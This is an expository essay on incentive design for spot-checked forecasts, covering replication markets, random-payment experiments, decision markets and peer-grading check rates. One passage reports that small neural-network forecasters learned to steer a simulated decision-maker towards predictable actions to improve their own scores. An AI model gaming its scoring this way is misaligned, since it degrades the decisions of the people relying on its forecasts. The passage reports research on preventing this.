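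Differences in feasibility within a field are harder to correct for. An online experiment takes a few weeks to repeat, whereas no team may be able to repeat a study that followed families for ten years. If no team could have repeated a study, its probability of being checked was zero, and no weight can correct for that. For the other studies, nobody knows the probability that a willing and able team would come forward. Tyner and colleagues say it is easy to think of reasons why expensive research might be more replicable than cheap research, less replicable or about the same, so even the direction of any bias is unclear.

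The departure from random choice probably harmed the measurement more than the incentives. Traders in 2019 could respond only to what they expected then, and they had been promised a random choice in the invitation. Traders who believed this had no reason to favour any claim, whatever happened later, but those who foresaw that cheap studies would be easier to repeat did. If they could also see everything that made a study easy to repeat, their best forecast was still their honest estimate of its chance of replicating, but they had less to gain from thinking about the expensive studies.

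It would be worse if a hidden factor affected which claims were tested. Suppose, for illustration, that findings that hold up were one and a half times as likely as other findings to attract a replication team, perhaps because their authors shared materials more readily. A claim with a 50% chance of replicating would then have a 60% chance given that somebody tested it, and a trader who suspected this would do best by trading towards 0.6.

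Gordon planned two tests of whether people had guessed which claims would be checked. The survey asked forecasters how likely each claim was to be selected, and the first test would compare their answers with the actual selection. The second would compare how many shares traders held in checked and unchecked claims. The thesis had no results for either test because the pandemic had delayed the replications. The second test is more informative, since a trader may have a hunch about the checks without acting on it. But a difference in holdings would not by itself show that traders had guessed the selection, because they might prefer familiar, easily understood experiments, which are also easy to repeat and so may be checked more often.

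### What 37 checks can show

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) compared both teams' forecasts with an even smaller set of 37 independent, high-powered replications, about 1.2% of the original claims. A high-powered replication has a good chance of detecting the effect if it exists, usually because the sample is large.

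Replication Markets ranked a claim that replicated above one that did not 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.76), and it predicted 27 of 37 outcomes correctly (73%). The repliCATS groups had the same AUROC and predicted 25 of 37 correctly (68%). These figures are medians. Mody and colleagues also give ranges, such as 68% to 76% for the accuracy of Replication Markets. The ranges seem to cover different ways of combining the forecasts, so they don't include the uncertainty from having so few outcomes.

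That uncertainty is large. If the 37 claims were a simple random sample, a 95% interval for an accuracy of 27 out of 37 would run from about 57% to 85%. Someone tossing a coin would get 27 or more right less than 1% of the time, so the forecasts almost certainly contained some information about these claims. The AUROC of 0.76 also supports this. If roughly half of the claims replicated, its standard error is about 0.08, so it is about three standard errors above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

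The two teams are only two claims apart, which is too small a difference to rank them. The 37 outcomes are also too few to show whether the probabilities were well calibrated. If ten of the claims had forecasts near 70%, the number of successes would typically range from five or six to eight or nine, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Nor would 37 checks reliably distinguish an honest report of 0.7 from a report of 0.6, the comparison in the first section, because the honest forecaster's expected advantage is only about two thirds of its standard error.

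These intervals account only for chance in a random draw, not for biased selection, and the sample stopped being random when the organisers matched papers with teams. Whatever further standard reduced 139 completed replications to 37 may have added another bias. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts guessed correctly about three quarters of the time across a broader set of 132 replications. This makes it less likely that the 37 were a lucky subset, but the 132 had been through the same matching process.

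The closest test of whether the small chance of a check made the forecasts worse is a comparison with four earlier projects, in which researchers attempted to replicate every study that had a market. Liu and colleagues report that those markets correctly predicted the results of 73% of 104 studies. Replication Markets was equally accurate with around a 5% chance of a check, which is encouraging. But the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points either way, and the two sets of studies were different, so the small chance of a check could have reduced accuracy considerably without this comparison showing it.

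The starting prices weaken the comparison further. The earlier projects had shown that findings with small p-values were more likely to replicate. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Replication Markets therefore opened each claim at 0.8, 0.4 or 0.3 according to its p-value. Even without any trades, these prices would have counted as predictions of success for every claim with a p-value of 0.001 or less and of failure for all the others. To judge whether the incentive worked, we would need to know how much the traders improved on the opening prices, which Gordon also planned to measure.

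In the opening survey, participants expected 49% of claims to replicate, which was almost exactly the actual rate. They also expected economics to have the highest rate, and psychology and education to tie for the lowest. In the completed replications, economics had the lowest rate and education the highest. These results don't support the participants' ranking, but they are also weak evidence about which field is more reliable. Tyner and colleagues found that chance could easily produce differences between fields this large, and the education figure is based on 13 papers.

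### Predicting a researcher's verdict

Most of the trouble with the SCORE checks came from how hard it is to replicate a study at all. Gooen (2018), in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, proposed forecasts that are easier to check. Forecasters predict what a trusted evaluator would conclude about each of many items, and the evaluator then examines only a random few. The forecasts serve as estimates for the rest.

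Gooen, Lagerros and others tried this in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. Forecasters predicted what the researcher Elizabeth Van Nostrand would conclude about claims concerning the Industrial Revolution, and she evaluated a random subset of the claims. Forecasters from the organisers' wider network predicted her conclusions better than online crowdworkers did. The experiment was small and exploratory, and the two groups differed in background as well as in how they were recruited, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to knowledge and how much to effort.

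One advantage of this design over SCORE is that a researcher can reach some verdict on almost any historical claim in an afternoon. Every claim can therefore have a real chance of being checked, and the claims that are checked are much more likely to be the ones drawn at random. The drawback is that a proper score rewards forecasters for predicting the researcher's verdicts, even when those verdicts are wrong. If she tends to be too sceptical of a certain kind of source, forecasters can expect to score best by being too sceptical of it as well.

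### Do people take a small chance of payment seriously?

Neither project cleanly tested whether people behave as the theory predicts, because neither randomly assigned forecasters to a high or low chance of being scored. Experimental economists have studied a closely related question for decades. Their participants often make twenty or more decisions, and the experimenter pays them for only one, chosen at random at the end. With twenty decisions, each has a 5% chance of being chosen.

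In *Incentives in Experiments*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018) worked out when paying for one randomly drawn decision is sound. They assume that people prefer one set of possible payments to another if it is at least as good whatever the draw and better for some draws. A participant who gives a worse answer to question 7 then loses if the experimenter draws question 7 and gains nothing if the experimenter draws another, so it's best to answer every question as if it were the only one. They also prove that, under this assumption alone, paying for one random decision is essentially the only method that works.

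Paying people for every choice they make can distort those choices, because the payments add up. Someone who has made several risky choices may play safe on the next one to protect the total. A forecaster who receives the sum of 500 scores may do the same, for example if many of the questions depend on the same election. Paying for only one choice, picked at random, removes this reason to play safe.

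The evidence on how people actually behave is mixed, though it is encouraging in the simplest cases. In *On the Validity of the Random Lottery Incentive System*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) compared people who made many choices, one of which would count, with people who made only one real choice. They found no significant evidence that the other choices affected people's answers.

Other experiments found that presentation affects people's choices. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, asked people to choose between a sure payment and a gamble. People took the gamble more often when the choice was one row in a list than when they faced it alone. Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated Decisions*, also found a problem with lists, but it went away when they showed each choice on its own screen in random order. Seeing all the questions on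 one page, as some forecasters do, is more like choosing from a list. So was trading in Replication Markets, where traders could see every claim in a round and had one budget for all of them.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a forecaster who will probably receive nothing. *Random Incentive Systems in a Dynamic Choice Experiment* (Baltussen, Post and colleagues, 2012) used a game modelled on a television show in which contestants choose between a bank's offer and an unknown prize. When the researchers paid only a random subset of participants, people took more risks than when everyone was sure to be paid. When every participant was paid for one randomly chosen game, average risk-taking was normal, but the results of earlier games affected later choices. Both kinds of random payment led to more errors.

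In all of these experiments, people chose between gambles, whereas a forecaster reports a probability. The results make it plausible that people respond sensibly to a 5% chance of a noticeable payment when they consider questions one at a time, but they do not show how hard someone will work on question 212 of 300 for a 5% chance of receiving a few dollars several years later.

### Risk aversion and payment in lottery tickets

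The proof that honesty is best assumes that a forecaster cares only about the average payment. Most people also dislike risk, and a proper score is a risky payment. Suppose the forecaster receives S × (1 − Brier loss) dollars, so that S is the payment for a perfect forecast. Let u be the forecaster's utility from money, and let u₁ and u₀ be the extra utility of one more dollar when the event happens and when it does not. The best report r then satisfies

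r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × (u₁/u₀).

A risk-neutral forecaster values a dollar equally in both cases, so the last factor is 1 and the best report is p. Now suppose a risk-averse forecaster believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. Reporting more than 0.5 brings a higher payment if the event happens, and the forecaster values an extra dollar less when they have more money, so u₁ is smaller than u₀ and the best report is less than 0.7. Risk aversion moves reports towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whether or not the event happens.

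The check probability does not appear in the formula. An unchecked forecaster gets the same amount whatever they report, so lowering the chance of a check doesn't change their best report if S stays the same. But S is usually raised to make up for a low chance of a check. For example, a forecaster might have $1,000 and a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth, a standard model of moderate risk aversion. If they believe the probability is 0.7, their best report is about 0.69 when a check is certain and a perfect forecast pays $100. It falls to about 0.65 when the chance of a check is one in twenty and a perfect forecast pays $2,000, even though the average payment for any given report is the same.

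If a forecaster is indifferent to risk, dividing each score by the probability of a check makes honest reporting the best strategy. Other forecasters do best by reporting something close to their true beliefs, and the difference will be small if the payments are small compared with their wealth. The difference could matter more when check probabilities vary, because rarely checked predictions have the largest weights and forecasters will distort those the most.

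Another remedy experimenters use is to pay in lottery tickets instead of dollars. The prize is fixed, and the score determines the chance of winning it. If that chance is 1 minus the Brier loss, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening has a 79% chance of winning if they report 0.7 and a 75% chance if they report 0.5. Because the only possible results are winning and not winning, anyone who wants the prize prefers the higher chance, however much they dislike risk. A random check multiplies both chances by the same number, so the honest report still gives the higher chance. Hossain and Okui (2013) developed a general version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*.

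Tickets are awkward to combine with weights because a chance of winning can't be more than 1. If people check half of the medical answers and one in twenty of the others, the scorer can't multiply the chance of winning by 20. The scorer can instead divide the chance by ten for checked medical answers and leave it unchanged for other checked answers. The overall chance of winning is then 5% of 1 minus the Brier loss for both kinds of answer. The stakes can only be raised by offering a bigger prize.

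Forecasters may also misunderstand the tickets. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule and found that people reported less truthfully when they had information about the incentives. Their errors tended towards the middle of the scale, as risk aversion would have caused under ordinary payments. An organiser who pays in tickets may therefore get more truthful reports by telling forecasters, truthfully, that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, and sharing the formula with anyone who asks.

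## A decision market that chose which studies to replicate

Prices in Replication Markets had no effect on which claims researchers tested. But someone who can afford only 26 replications may want to use the forecasts to choose them, for example by testing the findings that look least reliable. Market prices then determine which forecasts get checked, and traders can profit by influencing that choice.

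The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999 as a way to choose between actions. The organiser opens one prediction market for each possible action, and traders forecast what would happen if the organiser took that action. The organiser then takes the action with the best forecast, pays out on that action's market according to the result, and cancels the other markets.

### How a false forecast can pay better than an honest one

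Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. Experts give forecasts one after another, and the company pays each expert for how much their forecast improves on the previous one, as measured by the quadratic score. For two outcomes, this score is 1 minus twice the Brier loss, so an expert who believes the probability is p and changes the forecast from q to p expects to earn 2(p − q)².

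The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind. The expert then earns nothing, because the solar market is cancelled and the expert has not improved the wind forecast.

If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. The expert loses nothing by lying about wind, because nobody will find out how the wind investment would have done. The company has a 1/3 chance of a profit when it could have had a 2/5 chance.

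In the example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster gained by steering the decision towards the more predictable action. Paying for improvement removes that motive, because an unpredictable outcome lowers the expected scores of the old and new forecasts equally. But it gives experts a reason to prefer whichever action the market is most wrong about. In their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues describe a manager who uses a decision market to hire one of two software developers. The market forecast is a 60% chance that developer A will finish on time and an 80% chance that developer B will. An expert who believes the chances are 70% and 80% can profit by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A.

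### Giving every action a chance

The remedy has two parts. The company chooses its action by a lottery in which every action has some chance, and it divides the expert's score by the probability of the action that the lottery picks. Let π be the probability of an action and s the score the expert would expect if the company took it. The expected payment is

sum over all actions of π × (s/π) = sum over all actions of s.

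This is the same cancellation that makes weighted spot-checks work. The expert expects to earn as much as if the company could try every action and pay out on every market. The probabilities cancel out of that total, so the expert gains nothing by changing them.

The table shows what the last expert in the energy example can expect to earn if the company gives the more promising investment a 90% chance and the other 10%.

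| How the company decides and pays | Honest report | Claiming wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the more promising action | 0 | 0.222 |
| 90:10 lottery, scores not divided | 0.022 | 0.168 |
| 90:10 lottery, scores divided by the probability | 0.222 | −0.098 |

The lottery removes the reason to lie only if the company also divides the scores. With both in place, even a small lie lowers the expert's expected payment. For example, putting wind just below 1/3 would make solar the favourite but reduce the expected payment from 0.222 to about 0.213.

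The company can set the lottery's odds after the forecasts are final, as long as the experts trust that every action will have a chance of being chosen. But the guarantee applies to each forecast on its own, so someone who plans to trade again may still gain by misleading the other traders now and correcting their mistakes afterwards, as in an ordinary prediction market.

The lottery is necessary however the experts are paid, because Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action always has a probability above zero. Suppose that the company would never choose wind after some set of final forecasts, and that two experts agree about solar but disagree about wind. With those final forecasts, nobody will observe what wind would have done, so the disagreement doesn't affect what either expert can expect to earn from any report. Any report that is best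 for one is therefore also best for the other. That can't happen in a strictly proper market, where each expert's only best report is their own belief, because these two have different beliefs.

The theorem does not rule out payments that are merely proper, such as a fixed fee. The requirement is also slightly looser when the company consults a single expert instead of running a market. The company may then exclude an action after certain exceptional forecasts, but there are always almost identical forecasts after which it must give every action some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues doubt that this exception has much practical use.

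### How much the organiser might have to pay

An organiser who dislikes the lottery will want to make the chance of a bad action as small as possible. But if the lottery picks that action, the payment is divided by its probability, so a smaller probability means a larger payment.

Suppose each point of the quadratic score is worth $100 and the forecast for an action starts at 0.5. In an ordinary prediction market, the organiser can lose at most $50, which happens if the final forecast is certain and correct. This limit doesn't depend on the number of traders, because each is paid only for their own improvement to the score, and the improvements add up to the difference in score between the first and last forecasts. In a decision market, the $50 loss becomes $500 if the action had a 10% chance of being chosen, $5,000 if it had a 1% chance, and $50,000 if it had a 0.1% chance. If the organiser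 may set this probability as close to zero as they like, the loss has no upper limit.

The average payment does not rise, because the largest payments are the rarest. But the organiser has to be able to afford them, and experts who doubt that it can pay have less reason to be honest.

A fixed budget therefore sets a minimum probability for each action. In their earlier paper, Chen and colleagues calculate it as the most the organiser could owe on the action, before inverse-probability weighting, divided by the budget. Suppose both energy forecasts start at 0.5, and solar's ends at 0.8 and wind's at 0.4. At $100 a point, the organiser could owe up to $42 on solar, if it makes a profit, and up to $18 on wind, if it does not. With a budget of $200, the minimum probabilities are 21% for solar and 9% for wind. The other 70% can go to the favourite, so the company chooses solar with a probability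 of 91% and wind with a probability of 9%. A budget of $1,000 would reduce wind's probability to 1.8%. With less than $60, the minimum probabilities add up to more than 100%, so no lottery is affordable.

The organiser could also lower the value of a point, but experts would then have less reason to work on their forecasts.

In most real markets, people trade shares instead of reporting probabilities. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, worked out how to run a decision market this way. When an action has a 10% chance of being chosen, a share in one of its outcomes pays $10 if the organiser takes the action and that outcome happens, and nothing otherwise. Traders who only buy shares can't lose more than they paid for them, but the organiser can't know its largest possible loss in advance, because traders can buy as many shares as they like. For example, a trader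 could buy one "profit" share and one "loss" share in wind for a total of $1. Together these pay $10 if the company chooses wind, whether or not it makes a profit. The purchase doesn't change the forecast and gives the company no information about wind, but the company must still be able to pay the $10.

Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk. The organiser can also limit the risk by giving each trader a fixed number of tokens, which limits how many shares they can buy.

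### The market for 41 experiments

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues started with 41 social science experiments that the journal PNAS had published between 2015 and 2018. The participants in all 41 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The team picked one finding from each paper, and 162 researchers traded on which findings would replicate. Each trader received 100 tokens, worth $50. The traders made 4,412 trades over two weeks in November 2021.

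The traders knew that the team would replicate the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the 17 in between. A correct share paid 1 token if the study was in the top or bottom 12, and 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5 tokens if it was one of the two random picks. Shares in the other 15 studies paid nothing. Each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of being picked, so before the draw a correct share in it was worth an average of 8.5 × 2/17 = 1 token, the same as a correct share in the top or bottom group.

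Without the random picks, a trader who noticed that a study in the middle had the wrong price would have had no reason to correct it. The trader might even have pushed the price further from the truth to get the study into the top or bottom 12. Under the market's pricing formula, a single trader who spent all 100 tokens on one study could move its price from 0.50 to about 0.82, although other traders could then push it back.

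The larger payment gave shares in different studies the same average value, but not the same risk. If a trader thinks a finding has a 70% chance of replicating, a share that bets on it has a 70% chance of paying out if the study ends up in the top or bottom 12, but only about an 8% chance if it ends up in the middle. Risk-averse traders would therefore have preferred studies that looked certain to be chosen for replication. Even so, every study attracted at least 35 traders and 56 trades.

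Picking studies at random had less serious consequences than investing in the wrong kind of energy. The random picks took up two of the 26 replications, and replicating a study from the middle of the list does no harm. The market's choices also had no effect on whether a finding was true, so in this respect the market was more like a spot-check than like the energy company's decision.

### How well the prices predicted the results

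The team completed the replications in October 2023. They averaged 1,018 participants each, about 3.5 times as many as the original studies. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated (83%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 98%). Of the 12 with the lowest prices, four replicated (33%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 65%). Final prices averaged 87% in the first group and 30% in the second, so the average forecasts were close to the results.

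Across all 26 studies, the correlation between price and outcome was 0.505, with a 95% interval from 0.146 to 0.712. Holzmeister and colleagues call this "suggestive evidence" because the p-value was 0.008 and they had decided in advance to require one below 0.005. They had expected a correlation of about 0.67. They had also chosen mostly studies with extreme prices, which tends to raise the correlation, so 0.505 is probably an overestimate for all 41 studies.

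Of the 26 studies tested, 14 replicated, or 54%. Neither of the two randomly picked studies did. Those two represent all 17 studies in the middle, so each counts 8.5 times in an estimate of how many of the 41 findings would replicate. The weighted estimate is 14 out of 41, or 34%. It would have been 55% if one of the two had replicated, and 76% if both had. Picking two studies at random gave every study a chance of being tested, but two are far too few to measure the replication rate.

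The study also did not test whether the incentive worked, because it had no comparison market without the random picks or the larger payments. We can't infer from accurate prices in a single market whether traders would have manipulated prices under simpler rules. Perhaps they would have been honest anyway, out of professional interest or because $50 was too little to justify the effort of manipulation.

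The closest thing to a comparison is a survey that the same 162 people completed before trading began. They were not paid for accuracy, but their average answers had a correlation of 0.476 with the outcomes and about 0.9 with the final market prices. The average Brier loss was 0.188 for the market and 0.202 for the survey, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was suggestive evidence that the market had a lower average absolute error (0.353 against 0.421). Holzmeister and colleagues conclude that a simple poll may be a practical alternative. But the respondents knew they would soon trade on the same questions, which gave them a reason to think carefully. They also had little reason to lie, since their answers did not determine which studies the team would replicate.

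A direct test would randomly assign traders to one of two markets on the same studies, and only one market would have the random picks and larger payments. If the theory is right, traders in the market without them should neglect studies that seem likely to end up in the middle, and more of them should try to push prices into the top or bottom group.

Other organisers could use a different rule, such as replicating the studies with the lowest prices to look for false findings. Holzmeister and colleagues note that at least one study should still be picked at random. If the team had chosen 25 of its 26 replications by price and drawn only one of the remaining 16 studies at random, a correct share in that study would have had to pay 16 tokens. Traders would have faced more risk, and the organisers could have owed more on a single study.

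### Would anyone really take the worse option?

Managers are unlikely to hire the slower developer just because that developer was drawn in a lottery. Chen and colleagues themselves call doing so "simply not credible behavior". Once the forecasts are in, the manager does better by ignoring the lottery and hiring the favourite. If experts expect this, they have the same reason to lie as before. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds that people may not know exactly how likely they are to take each action, although the payments depend on that probability.

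Choosing at random sometimes does little harm. In the energy example, giving solar a 10% chance reduces the company's overall chance of a profit by only about 0.7 percentage points. The company could make its promise believable by having an outsider run the lottery in public. Random choice is much harder to accept when one of the options could be catastrophic. A hospital can't give patients a treatment it expects to kill them, even one time in a hundred, to keep its forecasters honest.

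The lottery also relies on experts caring only about their scores. A friend of developer B may overstate B's chances to get B the job, and dividing the score by a probability doesn't remove that incentive. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes a similar point about forecasters who have a stake in the decision. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to compensate such experts for what they lose when the decision goes against their interests, but the organiser would need to know how much each expert stood to lose.

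Some outcomes are visible whatever the decision-maker does. An investor deciding whether to buy a stock can see next month's price either way, as long as the purchase is too small to move it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) points out that an adviser's recommendation can then be scored even if nobody follows it. Such cases don't need a lottery, because the advice doesn't affect which outcome people can see.

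#### Asking for a recommendation

When the outcomes of rejected actions stay hidden, the company can ask one expert which action to take. If the expert receives a share of any profit, they will want the company to choose the more profitable action, and the company can follow the advice every time. The company can also get an honest forecast for the recommended action. Suppose r is the expert's stated chance of a profit, and the company pays 2r − r² if there is a profit and charges the expert r² if there is not. An expert who believes the chance is p then expects to earn

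p² − (r − p)².

The best report is r = p, which gives an expected payment of p². This payment is highest for the action with the best chance of a profit. The expert in the energy example would expect 0.16 for recommending wind and 0.11 for solar, so they would recommend wind and honestly report a 2/5 chance of a profit.

This approach gives the company no forecast for the action it rejects. It also works only for a single expert, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to combine the advice of several. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) call the existing methods for a single expert "partial workarounds" in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*.

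The expert's report may also be less informative if the company cares about the size of the profit as well as whether there is one. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies experts who both recommend an action and predict its results. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, it found that the company can give such an expert a reason to report only one thing honestly, the expected value of the recommended action. The company could learn the average profit to expect, but not the chance of a ruinous loss. Boeken and colleagues show that the company can do better under narrower conditions by paying mainly for results and adding a small proper score for the forecast. This works if the actions differ enough in value, but if they are nearly equal, the extra score could lead the expert to recommend the wrong one.

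Hudson raises a more basic difficulty. Payment by results requires someone to put a value on every possible result, which is easy for a company that wants profit but much harder for a government choosing between policies. The expert might also gain from actions that change what the decision-maker values or make it harder to report the results honestly.

#### Forecasting something the organiser can already see

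*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes scoring forecasts against a proxy, which is evidence related to the outcome but available before the decision. The organiser keeps this evidence secret and asks the experts to predict it. The experts' payments no longer depend on which action the organiser takes, so the organiser can always take the best one.

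In the simulation, the organiser and the forecasters each receive a signal about one of two actions. The signal is positive two thirds of the time if the action would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. A forecaster who believes an action has a probability p of success should therefore assign a positive signal a probability of 1/3 + p/3. A belief of 0.4 becomes a forecast of about 0.467, which the organiser can convert back. The organiser's signal covers only one action, but which one doesn't depend on the forecasts, so it works like a plain random check.

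The drawback is that the signal is a weak guide to success. An error of 0.3 in a forecaster's belief changes the forecast of the signal by only 0.1, so the expected penalty is a ninth of what it would be if the organiser scored the belief against the outcome. The organiser can compensate by multiplying the payments by nine.

An organiser without a signal could get one by giving an adviser a share of the profits, or by asking two people for their signals and paying them according to how well they agree. Both versions depend on the participants not colluding. Like the version in which the organiser already has a signal, they also assume that the signals are independent apart from their connection to the outcome. If the organiser and the experts have all read the same mistaken report, the experts will do best by predicting the organiser's mistake.

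After about five million rounds of learning, the simulated organiser and three simulated forecasters made decisions as good as those of a statistical model given all their signals. Wang and Pfeiffer did not test the method on people, who would have far fewer chances to learn it.

#### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson has two forecasters predict the results of every action and rewards each with their own score minus the other's. If one steers the decision towards a more predictable action, both scores rise by the same amount and the difference stays at zero. If one makes a false claim about an action, the other can outscore them by telling the truth. Hudson proves that if both forecasters know the true probabilities, the decision-maker can always take the best action and will get an honest forecast for it.

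This is consistent with the theorem about full support, because the forecasters have no strict incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for some of those actions can include them in a lottery and still give the catastrophic ones no chance.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. Networks trained in the ordinary way learned to steer the simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but their forecasts across all eight got worse, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Networks trained against copies of themselves became more accurate on both measures, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

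Copies of the same network have almost the same information, but traders in a market usually don't. A trader who knows that a rival is wrong about solar gains when the company chooses solar, as the expert in the energy example did. Hudson's proof therefore does not cover the case where a market is most useful, when people know different things.

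## Peer grading: how often a teacher must check

A decision market can work with any check probability above zero if the experts already know what they believe and the organiser can afford the payments. But students who grade each other's essays have to read them first, and if the teacher checks too few of their grades, reading isn't worth the effort.

### Honesty at any rate, effort only above a threshold

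Suppose a student has to state the probability that an essay deserves to pass. Without reading it, the student believes 0.5. Reading it would move that belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, which reduces the expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.09, a gain of 0.16. Let x be the check rate, S the payment for a perfect forecast, and c the cost of the effort in dollars. A checked student receives S × (1 − Brier loss), so reading pays only if

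x × S × 0.16 ≥ c.

If a perfect forecast pays $10 and the effort of reading the essay costs the student 40 cents, the teacher must check at least 25% of the forecasts to make reading worthwhile. At 20%, reading raises the student's expected pay by only 32 cents, so the student does best to skip it and report 0.5. That report is honest, and the scoring rule is still proper, but the teacher learns nothing about the essay.

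Some proper rules need fewer checks than the Brier loss to produce the same effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020) looked for the proper rule that rewards effort most when no payment can exceed a fixed limit. For a single yes-or-no question, the best rule depends only on whether the report is above or below what the student would have believed without reading. In the example, it pays $10 if the report is on the correct side of 0.5 and nothing otherwise. A student who reads is on the correct side 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one who guesses, so reading earns an extra $4 per check instead of the $1.60 under the Brier loss, and a check rate of 10% is enough. The relative advantage grows when reading is less informative. If reading moved the belief only to 0.6 or 0.4, the gain would be ten times as large as under the Brier loss.

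However, this rule is not strictly proper. It gives the same reward for a report of 0.6 as for 0.9, so a student who believes 0.9 has no particular reason to report it. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a small amount of a strictly proper score solves this and barely reduces the reward for effort.

Teachers often grade essays on several elements, such as argument and evidence. Li and colleagues show that scoring a student's forecast for each element and averaging the scores can waste most of the incentive to read the essay. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no elements, the student starts at 0.5 on each, and reading has a one in ten chance of settling any given element. With averaging, reading is worth only 5% of the maximum payment. If students forecast every element but choose which forecast the teacher scores, they can pick one they are sure about. Reading is then worth about 33% of the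 maximum, because there is a 65% chance that it settles at least one element.

### The lowest rate that makes reading worthwhile

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies a simpler task in which students report one of two grades, "good" or "bad". Reading the essay takes effort c and gives the student an impression that may be wrong. With probability x, a teaching assistant checks the grade by reading the essay and forming an independent impression, which may also be wrong. The student gets a reward R if there is a check and the two grades match, and nothing otherwise.

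Let P_aa be the probability that two careful readers both call an essay good, P_bb the probability that both call it bad, and P_ab the probability that one particular reader calls it good and the other calls it bad. A student who reads and reports honestly matches the assistant with probability P_aa + P_bb. If "good" is the more common grade, the best guess without reading is "good", which matches with probability P_aa + P_ab. Reading therefore raises the chance of a match by P_bb − P_ab, and it pays if x × R × (P_bb − P_ab) is at least c. The minimum check rate is

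x* = (c/R) / (P_bb − P_ab).

Suppose 60% of essays are good and every reader, including the assistant, is right 90% of the time. Then P_aa is 0.49, P_bb is 0.33 and P_ab is 0.09. Careful students match the assistant 82% of the time, and students who always say "good" match 58% of the time. The denominator is the difference, 0.24. If the effort of reading is worth 6% of the reward, c/R is 0.06 and the assistant must check 0.06/0.24, or 25%, of the grades.

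Students who have read the essay have no reason to misreport their opinion of it. Someone who thinks it is good has an 84% chance of matching the assistant by saying so, and someone who thinks it is bad has a 79% chance. Real students differ in how burdensome they find the work. A 25% check rate motivates everyone who would do the work for 6% of the reward or less, and the rest will guess.

### Larger rewards and noisy checkers

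Doubling the reward halves the minimum check rate, to 12.5% in the example. The student still receives the same amount on average, because the reward is twice as large but given half as often. In principle, a teacher who could offer rewards of any size would need almost no checks.

A teacher can assign only so much of the course grade to reviewing, so Zarkoob and colleagues treat the reward as fixed and try to reduce the assistant's work. Harsh penalties would have the same effect as large rewards, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) that you can't make people pay for bad work in most real applications.

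Large rewards for rare checks also make a student's mark depend more on luck. Suppose each student grades 33 essays in a term. At a 25% rate, the assistant checks about eight of them. If the teacher makes the reward ten times as large and cuts the rate to 2.5%, 43% of students will never be checked, and under the rule above they will get nothing, even if they graded carefully all term. Of the careful students who are checked once, 18% will lose the whole reward because they or the assistant made a mistake.

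Errors by students and assistants also raise the minimum rate. In the example, a perfect assistant would need to check only 20% of the grades instead of 25%. If the students and the assistant were each right 80% of the time, the minimum rate would be 50%. If they were each right 70% of the time, careful students would match the assistant only four percentage points more often than those who always said "good". The formula then gives a rate of 150%, so even checking every grade wouldn't make reading worthwhile for students. The teacher would have to raise the reward or train the assistant.

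The teacher must also check more often when most essays deserve the same grade. With 80% good essays and 90% accuracy, a grader who always says "good" matches the assistant 74% of the time, while one who reads carefully still matches 82% of the time. The minimum checking rate rises from 25% to 75%.

### Paying students to agree with each other

Several students usually grade each essay, so when the assistant does not check, the teacher could reward them for agreeing with each other. Methods that reward people based on how their reports compare with others' are called peer prediction. In a well-designed scheme, a student who expects the others to read and report honestly does best by doing the same.

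The weakness is that students can also agree without reading. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that anyone can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance. Students who all grade by length will agree more often than careful readers do. Gao and colleagues prove that a scheme that uses only students' reports, and is designed without knowing how careful reports would be distributed, can't guarantee that careful grading gives everyone the highest reward. The same pattern of agreement could come from reading or from looking at the length.

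Gao and colleagues then compare two ways of rewarding students whose grades the assistant does not check. One gives every such student the same fixed reward, and the other sets rewards by peer prediction. They prove that every peer-prediction method they knew of needs more checks than the fixed reward does, even though peer prediction uses extra information.

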